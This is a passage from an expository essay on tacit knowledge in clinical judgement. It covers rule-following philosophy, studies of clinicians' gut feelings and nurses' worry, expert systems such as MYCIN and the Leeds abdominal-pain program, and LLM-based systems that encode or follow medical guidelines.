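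The three kinds can be hard to separate in practice. *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* (Thornton, 2006) describes Collins's study of scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. Nobody succeeded using written sources alone, or with help only from somebody who had never built one. Even a scientist who already had a working laser struggled to build a second. Collins noticed that the wires in the two machines differed in thickness and thought this might matter, but the scientist ignored it and was right. He could have written down that wire thickness was unimportant, but he could not have listed everything else that was unimportant, because that list has no end. A doctor reading the ECG of a shivering patient similarly has to know which wobbles in the trace to ignore.

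### Why no rule can settle its own application

It might seem that tacit knowledge matters only where the rules are incomplete. Thornton, a British philosopher, argues that it is needed to follow even the clearest rule. He takes the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein and from John McDowell, a later philosopher who developed it. It runs as follows:

1. Someone who follows a rule must apply it to new cases. The instructions and examples they learned from are limited in number, but the possible cases are not.
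2. Any limited set of examples fits more than one way of continuing. A pupil told to keep adding 2 might write 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008. Everything up to 1000 fits both the teacher's rule and the pupil's.
3. The teacher can explain how to apply the rule. But the explanation is itself a kind of rule, which the pupil can also apply in more than one way, so it may need an explanation too, and so on without end.
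4. It does not help to suppose that a mechanism in the pupil's mind produces the right numbers. The pupil's past answers fit many possible mechanisms, some of which would give different answers later.
5. Yet people do follow rules, and they usually agree about who has made a mistake.
6. At some point, then, people must apply a rule without any further explanation. What they know at that point shows only in what they do, so it is tacit.

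Suppose a rule tells clinicians to treat a systolic blood pressure above 140. A reading taken just after the patient climbed the stairs should not count, so the committee adds "at rest". It then has to decide whether a patient who sat still for five minutes during an angry telephone call was at rest. A trained nurse can see that this reading should not count, without needing a further definition. Thornton makes a similar point about diagnostic flow charts, which rely on the doctor's background knowledge without specifying how much is enough. Readers don't need this spelled out.

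A rule is most likely to fail in this way when the person applying it lacks background knowledge that its writers took for granted. William Mead's mother told the call adviser that her son was limp but not floppy. Whoever wrote the script presumably expected callers to use "floppy" as a paediatrician would. A definition might have helped, but she would still have had to apply it herself, at home with a sick child.

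### What the argument does not show about machines

Wittgenstein's argument about rules does not show that computers cannot exercise judgement because they follow explicit rules. His main example is adding 2, which a pocket calculator does without error. If the argument proved that a machine could not apply a medical rule correctly, it would also prove that a calculator could not add. The calculator does not need an endless series of explanations, because its circuits continue the series in one way, as a trained pupil does.

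A defender of the argument could reply that the calculator does not really follow a rule and only produces marks that people count as right or wrong. That may be true, but it is a claim about whether machines understand, and a patient mainly needs the advice to be right.

The argument counts against any plan to write down in advance everything a clinician needs to know. It counts much less against a learned model, which starts from many examples and goes on to new cases without anyone stating the principle. McDowell describes human pupils in nearly the same way. They see a few examples, hear some discussion of why each is correct, and then continue by themselves.

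Thornton gives a reason to be careful with such models. He argues that people agree about how to go on because they share the same basic reactions, which a machine may not share. A model could therefore agree with clinicians on a thousand ordinary cases and then diverge on an unusual one, like the pupil at 1000, and testing it on more ordinary cases would not reveal the problem. Clinicians also diverge from one another. For example, doctors in different countries differ on when to treat tuberculosis. A fair comparison would therefore measure the model's divergence against theirs.

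Thornton's argument does not show how soon a particular rule will stop giving clear guidance. It applies equally to adding 2, which nobody disagrees about in practice, and to recognising severe frailty, which clinicians might often disagree about. Thornton accepts that written guidelines are useful to people with enough background skill. His argument shows that everyone relies on some unwritten judgement, but not that this judgement is any good.

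### Stages of skill

Tacit knowledge seems to grow with practice. In 1980 two brothers at the University of California, Berkeley, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, proposed that people acquire a skill in five stages. Applied to a ward nurse, they look something like this:

- A novice follows rules about things that anyone can recognise, such as calling a doctor if the systolic pressure drops below 90.
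- An advanced beginner also starts to notice signs that the rules do not define, such as a change in a patient's colour.
- A competent nurse has too many rules and signs to attend to, and so chooses a plan and decides which ones matter.
- A proficient nurse sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do.
- An expert usually sees what to do as well, and reasons step by step only when the case is strange.

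The Dreyfuses used this model to argue that a program built from an expert's rules could become competent but not expert, because experts no longer use the rules. This assumes that a machine must work as a human expert does. Chess was one of their main examples, and programs have since beaten the best players by calculating far more positions than any person could. The model also does not address whether an expert's immediate judgement is correct.

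### Mindlines

The Dreyfuses described individuals, but general practitioners build much of their working knowledge together. Gabbay and le May observed nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist over two years at a general practice in the south of England, then checked their findings at a second practice in the north (*Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”*, 2004).

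Gabbay and le May never saw a clinician follow the steps that advocates of evidence-based medicine recommend, which are to search for research, appraise it and apply it to the patient. Nor did anyone read a guideline during a consultation, except when pointing to a laminated one on the wall to explain something. One partner leafed through new guidelines as they arrived to check that nothing major needed changing. Clinicians relied mostly on "mindlines", the researchers' term for guidelines that people carry in their heads and adjust through experience, brief reading and conversations with trusted colleagues. A GP quoted in *How Knowledge Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians* describes them as "diffuse, often bending sets of influences".

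The practice's approach to statins shows how a mindline develops. At first, each doctor prescribed as they thought best and compared notes informally with the others. Later one of them led an audit, the group argued over the results, and someone agreed to read up on the details and report back. Doctors can take up a good guideline this way and adapt it to local patients. But these clinicians never explicitly checked the quality of the evidence, and assumed that a trusted colleague's view rested on good research.

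Both practices were well regarded, so the findings probably do not reflect poor clinicians, though two practices cannot represent all of general practice. Mindlines may also help explain why doctors override alerts. A doctor who accepts an alert that contradicts a mindline has to depart from what trusted colleagues do, on the advice of a program with which the doctor cannot discuss the case.

### When intuition deserves trust

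The psychologists Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Together they concluded that an intuition is trustworthy only if the situation is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice and good feedback. How confident the person feels is a poor guide to whether the intuition is trustworthy.

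Some medical specialties meet these conditions better than others. An anaesthetist who changes the dose of a drug often sees the patient's blood pressure respond within minutes, and so learns quickly. Radiologists who read mammograms also work with regular cues, but a cancer they missed may not be found for a year or more, perhaps at another hospital. Emergency doctors soon learn what was wrong with the patients they admit but may never hear about those they send home. This could be one reason the doctors in the American heart-attack study left so many high-risk patients untested. Psychiatrists who predict whether a patient will become violent years later have weak cues as well as slow feedback.

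Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau that broadly fits this pattern. It found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, and poor performance among psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Physicians and nurses appeared on both lists. The same doctor may have excellent intuition about one diagnosis and none about another, without feeling any difference.

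Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

### Gut feelings about sick children

Serious infection in children is hard for family doctors to learn to recognise, because only about five sick children in 1,000 have one and most of the rest recover whatever the doctor does. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether these doctors' intuitions are still informative.

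The study covered 3,890 children and young people with a recent acute illness who saw GPs or community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness seemed serious from the history and examination. The doctor also recorded any gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. A panel that did not know these answers then identified 21 children with a serious infection, defined as at least 24 hours in hospital with a confirmed illness such as pneumonia or meningitis.

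Gut feeling matters most when the examination is reassuring. Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

The doctors had a gut feeling about 2 of the 6 children who turned out to have a serious infection and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%). A gut feeling multiplied the odds of serious infection by 25.5, a figure called the likelihood ratio, compared with 8 for the earlier example of a hospital alert. About 4% of the children who prompted a gut feeling had a serious infection, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. Acting on every gut feeling would have caught two infections and raised 44 false alarms, which is worthwhile if the action is a second look but not if it is a night in hospital. Only two of the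 infected children prompted a gut feeling, so the true likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82.

Some of what the doctors sensed came from the parents. When parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones, the odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high, after adjustment for other features. Drowsiness, abnormal breathing and a history of convulsions also made the feeling more likely. Together, these features explained only about a third of the variation in when doctors had the feeling. The rest could be tacit knowledge, but it could equally be noise.

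A larger English study gives reason to doubt that the feeling adds much. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of them. Of these children, 1.8% were admitted to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for signs that clinicians had recorded, such as wheezing and skin drawn in around the ribs with each breath. The feeling was therefore informative, but a checklist could have captured most of the same information.

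The two studies measured somewhat different things. The English clinicians used "gut feeling" broadly, as the figure of 20% suggests, and their study counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including croup. When Turnbull and colleagues looked only at gut feelings about children whose illness seemed mild, they still found no clear link with admission. Antibiotics might have kept some of the children with a gut feeling out of hospital, although Turnbull and colleagues cite evidence against this. The English study also did not record whether parents thought the illness was unusual, which was the strongest contextual influence on the Belgian doctors.

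The setting and the clinician's seniority seem to matter too. In *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, a study of feverish children in hospital, the feeling that a child was seriously ill was of limited use, especially when it came from trainees. But in the other studies, more experienced clinicians' gut feelings were no more accurate, although these clinicians had them less often in Belgium and more often in England. This is what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions if years in practice bring little feedback.

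A rule can include a clinician's gut feeling without requiring an explanation for it. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe one that rules out serious infection in children if the clinician has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child is not short of breath, has a temperature no higher than 39.5°C and, if aged 1 to 2.5 years, does not have diarrhoea. It detects 97% of serious infections and wrongly flags 13% of the other children.

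### Nurses' worry

Many hospitals let nurses call for urgent help when they are worried about a patient, even if the patient's measurements are normal. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, analysed 22 articles on the subject and note that the meaning of "worry" is not always clear. Nurses meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than family doctors do, because they watch the same patients for hours and soon find out which ones got worse.

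In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed. They collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer to intensive care. After a score of 3 or 4 the chance was 2.6% (likelihood ratio 17.8), and after a 4 it was 5.8% (likelihood ratio 40.4). Three reviewers who did not know the scores also examined 492 cases in which nurses had suspected that a patient was deteriorating, and confirmed 77% of them. They confirmed 68% of the cases from nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those from the others.

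A nurse's worry may help cause the transfer it predicts, because nurses who gave a score of 4 contacted a doctor or other senior clinician 98% of the time. Given the blinded reviews, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The nurses could also see the patients' blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate, which is a bigger problem for the tacit knowledge argument. Romero-Brufau and colleagues accept that they cannot separate intuition from ordinary reasoning about such facts. As with the Belgian parents, some of the information also comes from the patient. In *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical wards, nurses often worried because patients said they felt worse.

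### When "tacit" protects bias and habit

When a clinician cannot explain a decision, an observer cannot tell whether it reflects rare skill or only prejudice. *10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) describes research from Tanzania, where clinicians diagnose malaria far too often. The clinicians shared three unwritten beliefs: that malaria is easier to diagnose than other illnesses, that it is a more acceptable diagnosis, and that missing it is indefensible. They acquired these beliefs during training and kept them throughout their careers. The beliefs meet every description of a mindline, and they leave some patients with other infections untreated. One critic quoted in the paper worries that mindlines could "supply counterfeit evidence".

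The English children show how such a habit can survive. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children about whom they had a gut feeling and 26% of the others. Most children with coughs recover anyway, so a clinician who prescribes on a hunch nearly always sees the child get better and may credit both the hunch and the drug, which is a milder version of the typhoid physician's mistake.

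Replacing a clinician's visual judgement with a measurement does not guarantee fairness. Laghi and colleagues cite a study of more than 45,000 patients under anaesthesia in which pulse oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen in 2.1% of Black patients and 1.1% of white patients. Researchers could discover this fault by comparing the device's readings with blood samples. Hospitals seldom record clinicians' impressions in a form that anyone could check in the same way.

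Others can test a clinician's intuition even if the clinician cannot explain it. The Belgian doctors and the Mayo nurses only had to record their judgement before they knew the outcome. The same records could show whether a clinician's hunches are less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Without such records, the claim that a judgement rests on tacit knowledge deserves no more trust than any other untested claim.

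Records of this kind can show that a clinician is usually right, but they don't explain a particular judgement to the patient it affects. This matters more when the intuition leads to less care. Parents have little reason to object to a second examination prompted by a hunch, but if a doctor dismisses their worry on a hunch, they have no argument to answer. Van den Bruel and colleagues accordingly recommend that doctors respond to a gut feeling with a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and clear instructions to the parents about when to come back. The absence of a gut feeling is much weaker evidence, since the Belgian doctors had no such feeling about four of the six seriously ill children they had judged not to be seriously ill.

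## Writing expert judgement down as rules, or learning it from what experts do

A hospital can check whether a nurse's hunches are right without knowing what prompts them. But a program that gives the same advice when the nurse is away needs some version of what the nurse knows. Researchers have tried to capture this knowledge by asking experts to state it and by inferring it from what experts do.

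### Interviewing experts

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors often have to choose these drugs before a laboratory has identified the organism. The group questioned specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules, about 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. According to one rule in *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976), if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, grows in oxygen and does not hold a standard laboratory stain, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to a family of gut bacteria that includes E. coli.

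The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 with which the expert rates how strongly the conditions count for or against the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion, with positive factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as

a + b × (1 − a)

so the second rule removes part of the doubt that the first one left. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, quotes a rule that links steroid treatment to E. coli with a factor of 0.4, and another that links a very low white blood cell count to it with a factor of 0.75. A patient to whom both apply would get 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.85. That may be too high. Both facts matter because they suggest weakened defences against infection, so the formula may count the same evidence twice. MYCIN's builders had to look for such overlaps themselves.

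The builders concluded in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of their book on the project, that certainty factors were not really probabilities. An expert who gave a dangerous organism a high factor was combining how likely it was with how bad it would be to leave it untreated. In the terms of Pauker and Kassirer's formula, the factor combined p, B and H in one number. The builders could not separate them because the specialists were unwilling or unable to supply so many figures.

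In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the MYCIN program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and MYCIN each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one set came from a computer.

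| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", of 80 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings in 80, so the test suggests that it matched the specialists rather than surpassed them. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case four of them chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. People had already done part of the work by examining each patient and deciding what to record.

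Nobody ever tried MYCIN on a hospital ward. A consultation required 50 or 60 typed answers, and doctors could not enter a fact until the program prompted them for it, so phoning a specialist was easier.

The builders called knowledge acquisition, or getting expertise from people into a program, "the critical bottleneck". Experts' first attempts at rules were often too general, and a programmer usually had to translate them. Experts in more complex fields had less time to spare. The team had no method for reconciling the different concepts experts used, and put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. Experts found it easier to correct the program's advice on a particular patient than to criticise its rules in the abstract.

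### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey, a computer scientist in the MYCIN group, tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that they did not include their justification. One rule prohibited tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight, without recording that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child, because stained teeth are the lesser harm. MYCIN could not make that exception because its rule did not include the harm it was meant to prevent.

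Clancey also describes an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the fungus by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried it to the Bay Area. A doctor who understands how the fungus reaches people can explain how these patients caught it without travelling, but a program can't do this if it has only the link between travel and infection.

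Some of the reasons behind the rules can be written down. Clancey's group rebuilt the meningitis rules as NEOMYCIN, which kept the medical facts separate from the strategy for using them, but this took many hours of work with the people who had written the originals. When the group asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors often could not do so, or took a long time. Clancey's explanation is that they no longer think through the intermediate steps, which are the same for nearly every patient. Explanations also have no natural end, as each step in the tetracycline example has its own cause, down to the chemistry of the drug.

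More detail can make a rule less useful. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the example of a program with a strategy of asking broad questions before narrow ones. A programmer could replace the strategy with the exact conditions that make it sensible, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the narrow finding being rare. The program would then need information on whether the doctor was in a hurry, and it would no longer ask broad questions first in situations the programmer had not listed.

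### Asking experts for probabilities

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds instead used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities with new evidence, in a program for sudden abdominal pain. The program started with the frequency of each of seven diagnoses, then multiplied each frequency by how often that diagnosis produced the patient's symptoms and signs.

In the team's 1972 trial, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had "non-specific" pain, for which nobody found a serious cause. Suppose a certain kind of tenderness occurs in 70% of the first group and 20% of the second. For a patient with this tenderness, appendicitis gets a weight of 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.196 and non-specific pain gets 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.098, so appendicitis is twice as likely. If a clinician had guessed 50% and 35% instead, the weights would be 0.14 and 0.17, and the program would rank non-specific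 pain as more likely. Errors also multiply across findings, so exaggerating the ratio by 20% for each of ten findings would inflate the odds about sixfold.

Some researchers at the time hoped that clinicians' estimates of how often signs occur in a disease could replace large surveys of patients. Leaper, de Dombal and colleagues tested this in 1972. Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* reports that the diagnostic program did significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates than with frequencies counted in real patients. Doctors can evidently recognise appendicitis without being able to say accurately how often each of its signs occurs.

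Using the counted frequencies, the program correctly diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each one. It identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and following it would have led to six needless operations, compared with the more than 20 that surgeons performed. The program used findings that a doctor had collected at the bedside, so its advantage lay in combining them. It also failed on eight patients with conditions outside its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and a doctor had to notice that the program did not apply to them.

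A larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), covered 16,737 patients at eight centres. The accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% before the centres introduced the program to 65.3% afterwards. The program may not explain all of the improvement, because doctors also had to record their findings on a structured form, and Hasman reports that the form itself seemed to improve their diagnoses.

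Even this program depended on the skill of the doctors using it. The Leeds team had checked which signs different clinicians interpreted alike, dropped those on which they disagreed too much and defined the rest. Doctors at other hospitals still understood some of the terms differently and needed training. Hasman warns that such differences could make the program dangerous. Hine, Farion and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Making by Emergency Room Physicians and Residents*, found a similar problem in a trial of another system built from expert knowledge. Novices had difficulty obtaining inputs that required a physical examination, yet still used them in their decisions. A rule that reproduces an expert's reasoning can therefore fail when a beginner cannot detect the physical signs it uses.

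Few hospitals used the Leeds program regularly. A desktop version took about five minutes per patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients.

### Modelling the judge

If experts cannot report the weights they use, a researcher can infer them from their decisions. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg did this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula for each psychologist, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the true diagnosis and 1 means a perfect one, the psychologists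 averaged 0.28 and their formulas 0.31.

A little algebra shows how a copy can beat the original. A psychologist's judgement consists of what the formula predicts plus a departure from it. If R is the correlation between the judgements and the formula, then

accuracy of judge = R × (accuracy of formula) + √(1 − R²) × (accuracy of departures)

Each accuracy here is a correlation with the truth. Suppose that R is 0.8 and the formula's accuracy is 0.31. If the departures are random, caused by tiredness or by the previous case, their accuracy is 0 and the psychologist scores 0.8 × 0.31, or about 0.25. For the psychologist to match the formula, the departures would need an accuracy of about 0.10, because √(1 − 0.8²) is 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.10 makes up the missing 0.06. Departures that pick out real broken legs raise the psychologist's accuracy, but inconsistency lowers it, and for most of Goldberg's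 psychologists inconsistency had the larger effect.

The psychologists saw only the scores, so they had little chance to find a broken leg. The formulas were also not very good. In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported that a formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46 on the same data. A formula that gave every score equal weight reached 0.34, better than the average imitation of an expert. The psychologists' useful knowledge seems to have been which scores mattered and in which direction. Their sense of how much each one mattered added little or nothing.

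### Adding exceptions one case at a time

Paul Compton, an Australian computer scientist, helped to maintain a program that interpreted thyroid tests in Sydney in the 1980s. He noticed that experts seldom explain how they reached a conclusion. They justify it, and their justification depends on which alternative the listener has in mind. His method, ripple-down rules, therefore asks experts only to correct particular cases:

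1. The program gives its advice on a patient, and an expert reviews it.
2. If the advice is wrong, the program shows the earlier patient for whom the expert wrote the rule. The expert names a feature that distinguishes the two patients.
3. The program turns that feature into a new rule and attaches it, as an exception, to the rule that gave the wrong advice. The old rule stays as it was.

Suppose that an expert starts with a rule for a patient with kidney disease and high blood pressure:

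- **Rule 1.** If the patient has kidney disease and high blood pressure, advise an ACE inhibitor.
- **Rule 2, an exception to Rule 1.** If the patient has had angioedema from an ACE inhibitor, advise an ARB. The expert adds this when such a patient first appears.
- **Rule 3, an exception to Rule 2.** If the patient is pregnant, advise neither drug and refer to a specialist. The expert adds this for a pregnant patient with past angioedema, because ARBs can harm the fetus.

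For each new patient, the program tests Rule 1, then Rule 2 only if Rule 1 applies, then Rule 3 only if Rule 2 applies, and gives the advice of the last rule that applied. The first patient still gets an ACE inhibitor, because the later rules affect only patients with the features the expert named. The expert did not have to foresee either exception or reread the existing rules.

Suppose a pregnant patient has never had angioedema. Rule 1 applies and Rule 2 does not, so the program never reaches Rule 3. It advises an ACE inhibitor, which can also harm the fetus. The expert accounted for pregnancy in Rule 3, but that rule covers only patients with past angioedema. The expert has to add another pregnancy exception under Rule 1, and this patient is safe only if somebody checks the advice before acting on it.

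Ripple-down rules use the MYCIN team's observation that experts are best at correcting specific cases. They ease the bottleneck because the expert no longer needs a programmer to translate, though the program still depends on the expert. The method therefore suits work that an expert reviews anyway, such as the comments that a pathologist attaches to laboratory results. Pathologists at a Sydney hospital used it for this in the 1990s and wrote the rules themselves.

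### Learning from what nurses do

Nurses at the Mayo Clinic scored their worry at researchers' request. CONCERN, an early warning system tested in two American health systems, instead infers worry from the way nurses fill in the record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that a worried nurse could circle a value in red on a paper chart or put a coloured note at the front. In an electronic record, the nurse may add a comment to a measurement, but colleagues rarely look at it.

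CONCERN's designers used machine learning to find which patterns of charting predict that a patient will get worse. Suppose two patients have the same normal pulse and blood pressure on a ward where nurses take readings every four hours, but one patient's nurse has taken three extra sets since midnight and added a comment. A score based only on the measurements would rate them equally, while a system like CONCERN can give a higher risk to the patient with the extra readings and the comment. It then shows the warning to the whole care team, without the nurse having to say what looked wrong or a programmer having to write a rule about it.

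The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes a cluster-randomised design, which assigns the system at random to groups of patients rather than individuals. This suits a warning that a whole ward team can see. The planned outcomes included deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests and unexpected transfers to intensive care. The results, published in 2025, covered 74 hospital units and more than 60,000 hospital stays. At any given point in their stay, patients in units with CONCERN had about a 36% lower risk of dying than those in the other units. They were also about 25% more likely to have an unexpected transfer to intensive care, as one would expect if doctors acted earlier on nurses' worries.

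An effect on deaths this large needs to be replicated elsewhere. Because the comparison was with usual care, the trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' charting and how much from giving the team any regular warning to discuss.

CONCERN passes on nurses' judgement and does not replace it. On an understaffed ward, nurses may be too busy to take extra readings, so a sick patient could look safe. If a hospital ordered extra readings for everyone, they would no longer indicate that a nurse was worried. If nurses watch some groups of patients less closely than others, the system may underestimate the risk for those groups.

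### Having an LLM draft the rules

LLMs offer another way round the bottleneck, because they can read a guideline and draft the rules from it. Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Is What We Want*, describe a system of this kind, which they call a Large Language Expert. Color Health, an American company, built it to find out which tests a patient newly diagnosed with cancer still needs before treatment. It works in five steps:

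1. An LLM, OpenAI's o1 in the study, reads the guideline. It lists the possible recommendations, the yes-or-no questions on which they depend, and a logical formula for each recommendation.
2. Experts review the formulas and resolve contradictions and gaps.
3. For each patient, an LLM answers the questions from the medical record with "yes", "no" or "unknown" and cites the sentences it relied on. A clinician can correct the answers.
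4. Ordinary software applies the formulas to the answers, so the same answers always lead to the same recommendations.
5. The clinician reviews the list of tests.

The LLM therefore does the translation that programmers did for MYCIN, and a person can still read the rule behind each recommendation. When a guideline changes, an expert can edit the affected rule in English.

Color tested the system on the records of 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer from the University of California, San Francisco. It ran the system twice for each patient, first on records up to the diagnosis and then on records up to the start of treatment. A primary care doctor changed 260 of 12,532 answers (2.1%) and 135 of 2,971 recommended tests (4.5%). Al-Dajani and colleagues describe this as accuracy above 95%.

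Those figures measure how often one doctor left the output unchanged, and that doctor worked for Color, as did most of the paper's authors. The doctor took a median of 5.2 minutes to check the roughly 89 answers for a breast cancer record, or under four seconds each. Someone working at that speed, with the system's answer already on the screen, could easily miss errors, especially given automation bias. No second doctor compiled a list of tests independently. Even at face value, 135 changes in 200 runs means about two corrections for every three lists.

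Nearly half of the valid corrections to the tests involved dates. In one case the system gave a patient's age as 62 when she was 55. Programmers can fix such errors by using ordinary code for the arithmetic. Another 39% (about 49) came from what the researchers call clinical judgement, and they expect such corrections never to disappear. For example, the system recommended a PET-CT scan, which can show whether cancer has spread, because the patient had kidney failure and an enlarged heart. The doctor removed the recommendation, noting that neither condition was due to the cancer.

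This exception is easy to state, so somebody could add it to the rule. The new rule would depend on whether the cancer had caused the organ damage, and a person or a program would still need to work out the cause of this patient's kidney failure. Adding the condition moves the judgement from the recommendation to one of its inputs, much as the Leeds program left the examination of the abdomen to the doctor.

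### How much of expert judgement can a program hold?

People who believe programmers can encode most expert judgement have good evidence for tasks with clear boundaries. MYCIN matched specialists at choosing drugs from a written summary, and the Leeds program beat senior clinicians at combining their colleagues' findings. A program can also follow a written guideline almost perfectly. Lamy, Ellini and colleagues (2013), in *Use of the C4.5 machine learning algorithm*, ran 147,680 combinations of inputs through a program built from a French guideline on type 2 diabetes. They condensed the program's answers into a decision tree, and two physicians who compared the tree with the guideline found nothing missing or wrong. When the researchers deleted rules, the physicians spotted the errors. The test shows that the program agreed with the guideline, but not whether the guideline suited every patient.

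A more cautious view is that programmers can encode only the first of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge, the kind that experts could state but that nobody has yet written down. Examples are the danger of tetracycline to teeth and the signs that intensive care nurses recognised in infected newborns. Ripple-down rules collect such knowledge one piece at a time. On this view, rules cannot capture trained perception or social tact. Evidence for it includes the difficulties of the novices whom Hine and colleagues studied and the differences over terms that arose when the Leeds program moved to other hospitals.

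Clancey came to a more radical conclusion. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but wrote in 1993 that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." For Clancey, knowledge includes knowing how a rule relates to the practice it describes and when it misleads, and adding more rules does not supply this. The Bay Area outbreak is a good example. But MYCIN gave specialist-level advice on ten hard cases without any such understanding, so Clancey's argument does not show how well a program can perform on the cases its rules cover.

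A limit on written rules does not apply to every machine. Nobody programmed every feature of a blocked artery into the AI that reads ECGs, and CONCERN uses nurses' worry without a description of what prompts it. The cautious view therefore seems right about rules but too pessimistic about learned models, at least where there are many past examples to learn from, unlike in a new kind of outbreak, where there are none.

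A program that learns from experts' behaviour picks up their mistakes, as does one built from interviews. A model trained to copy the doctors in the American heart-attack study would learn to leave many high-risk patients untested. Goldberg's formulas were more consistent than the psychologists but kept their poor weights, and they were much less accurate than the formula fitted to the true diagnoses. If a hospital can find out what was wrong with its patients, it should train a model on that. Copying experts makes more sense for facts that only they can observe, such as how breathless a patient looks from the end of the bed.

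## Language models as followers of guidelines

A large language model can work straight from the guideline and the patient's notes, with no coded rule in between.

To avoid the rigidity of written rules, an LLM has to apply a guideline correctly when it fits the patient, for example by choosing the treatment for the right stage of cancer, and recognize when it doesn't fit. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, and most tests measure only the first.

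### Applying a guideline that fits

Cancer guidelines contain long decision trees. Each branch depends on a fact such as the stage of the disease or an earlier treatment, and one wrong turn can lead to the wrong drug. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested whether an LLM should make these turns itself. Their system, MedDEx, works in three steps:

1. An LLM reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of the facts that the guideline asks for.
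2. Ordinary software works out whatever follows from those facts, such as the stage of the cancer, and follows the tree to a branch.
3. The LLM writes the treatment plan, using the text of that branch.

The Large Language Expert from Color Health divides the work in much the same way, but Lu and colleagues also tested the same LLM without the software. One of their tests, MEGA-CDP, has 7,458 cases, each supplied with the guideline that applies to it. The LLM Qwen3-8B reached the guideline's conclusion in 83.2% of cases alone and 96.3% as part of MedDEx.

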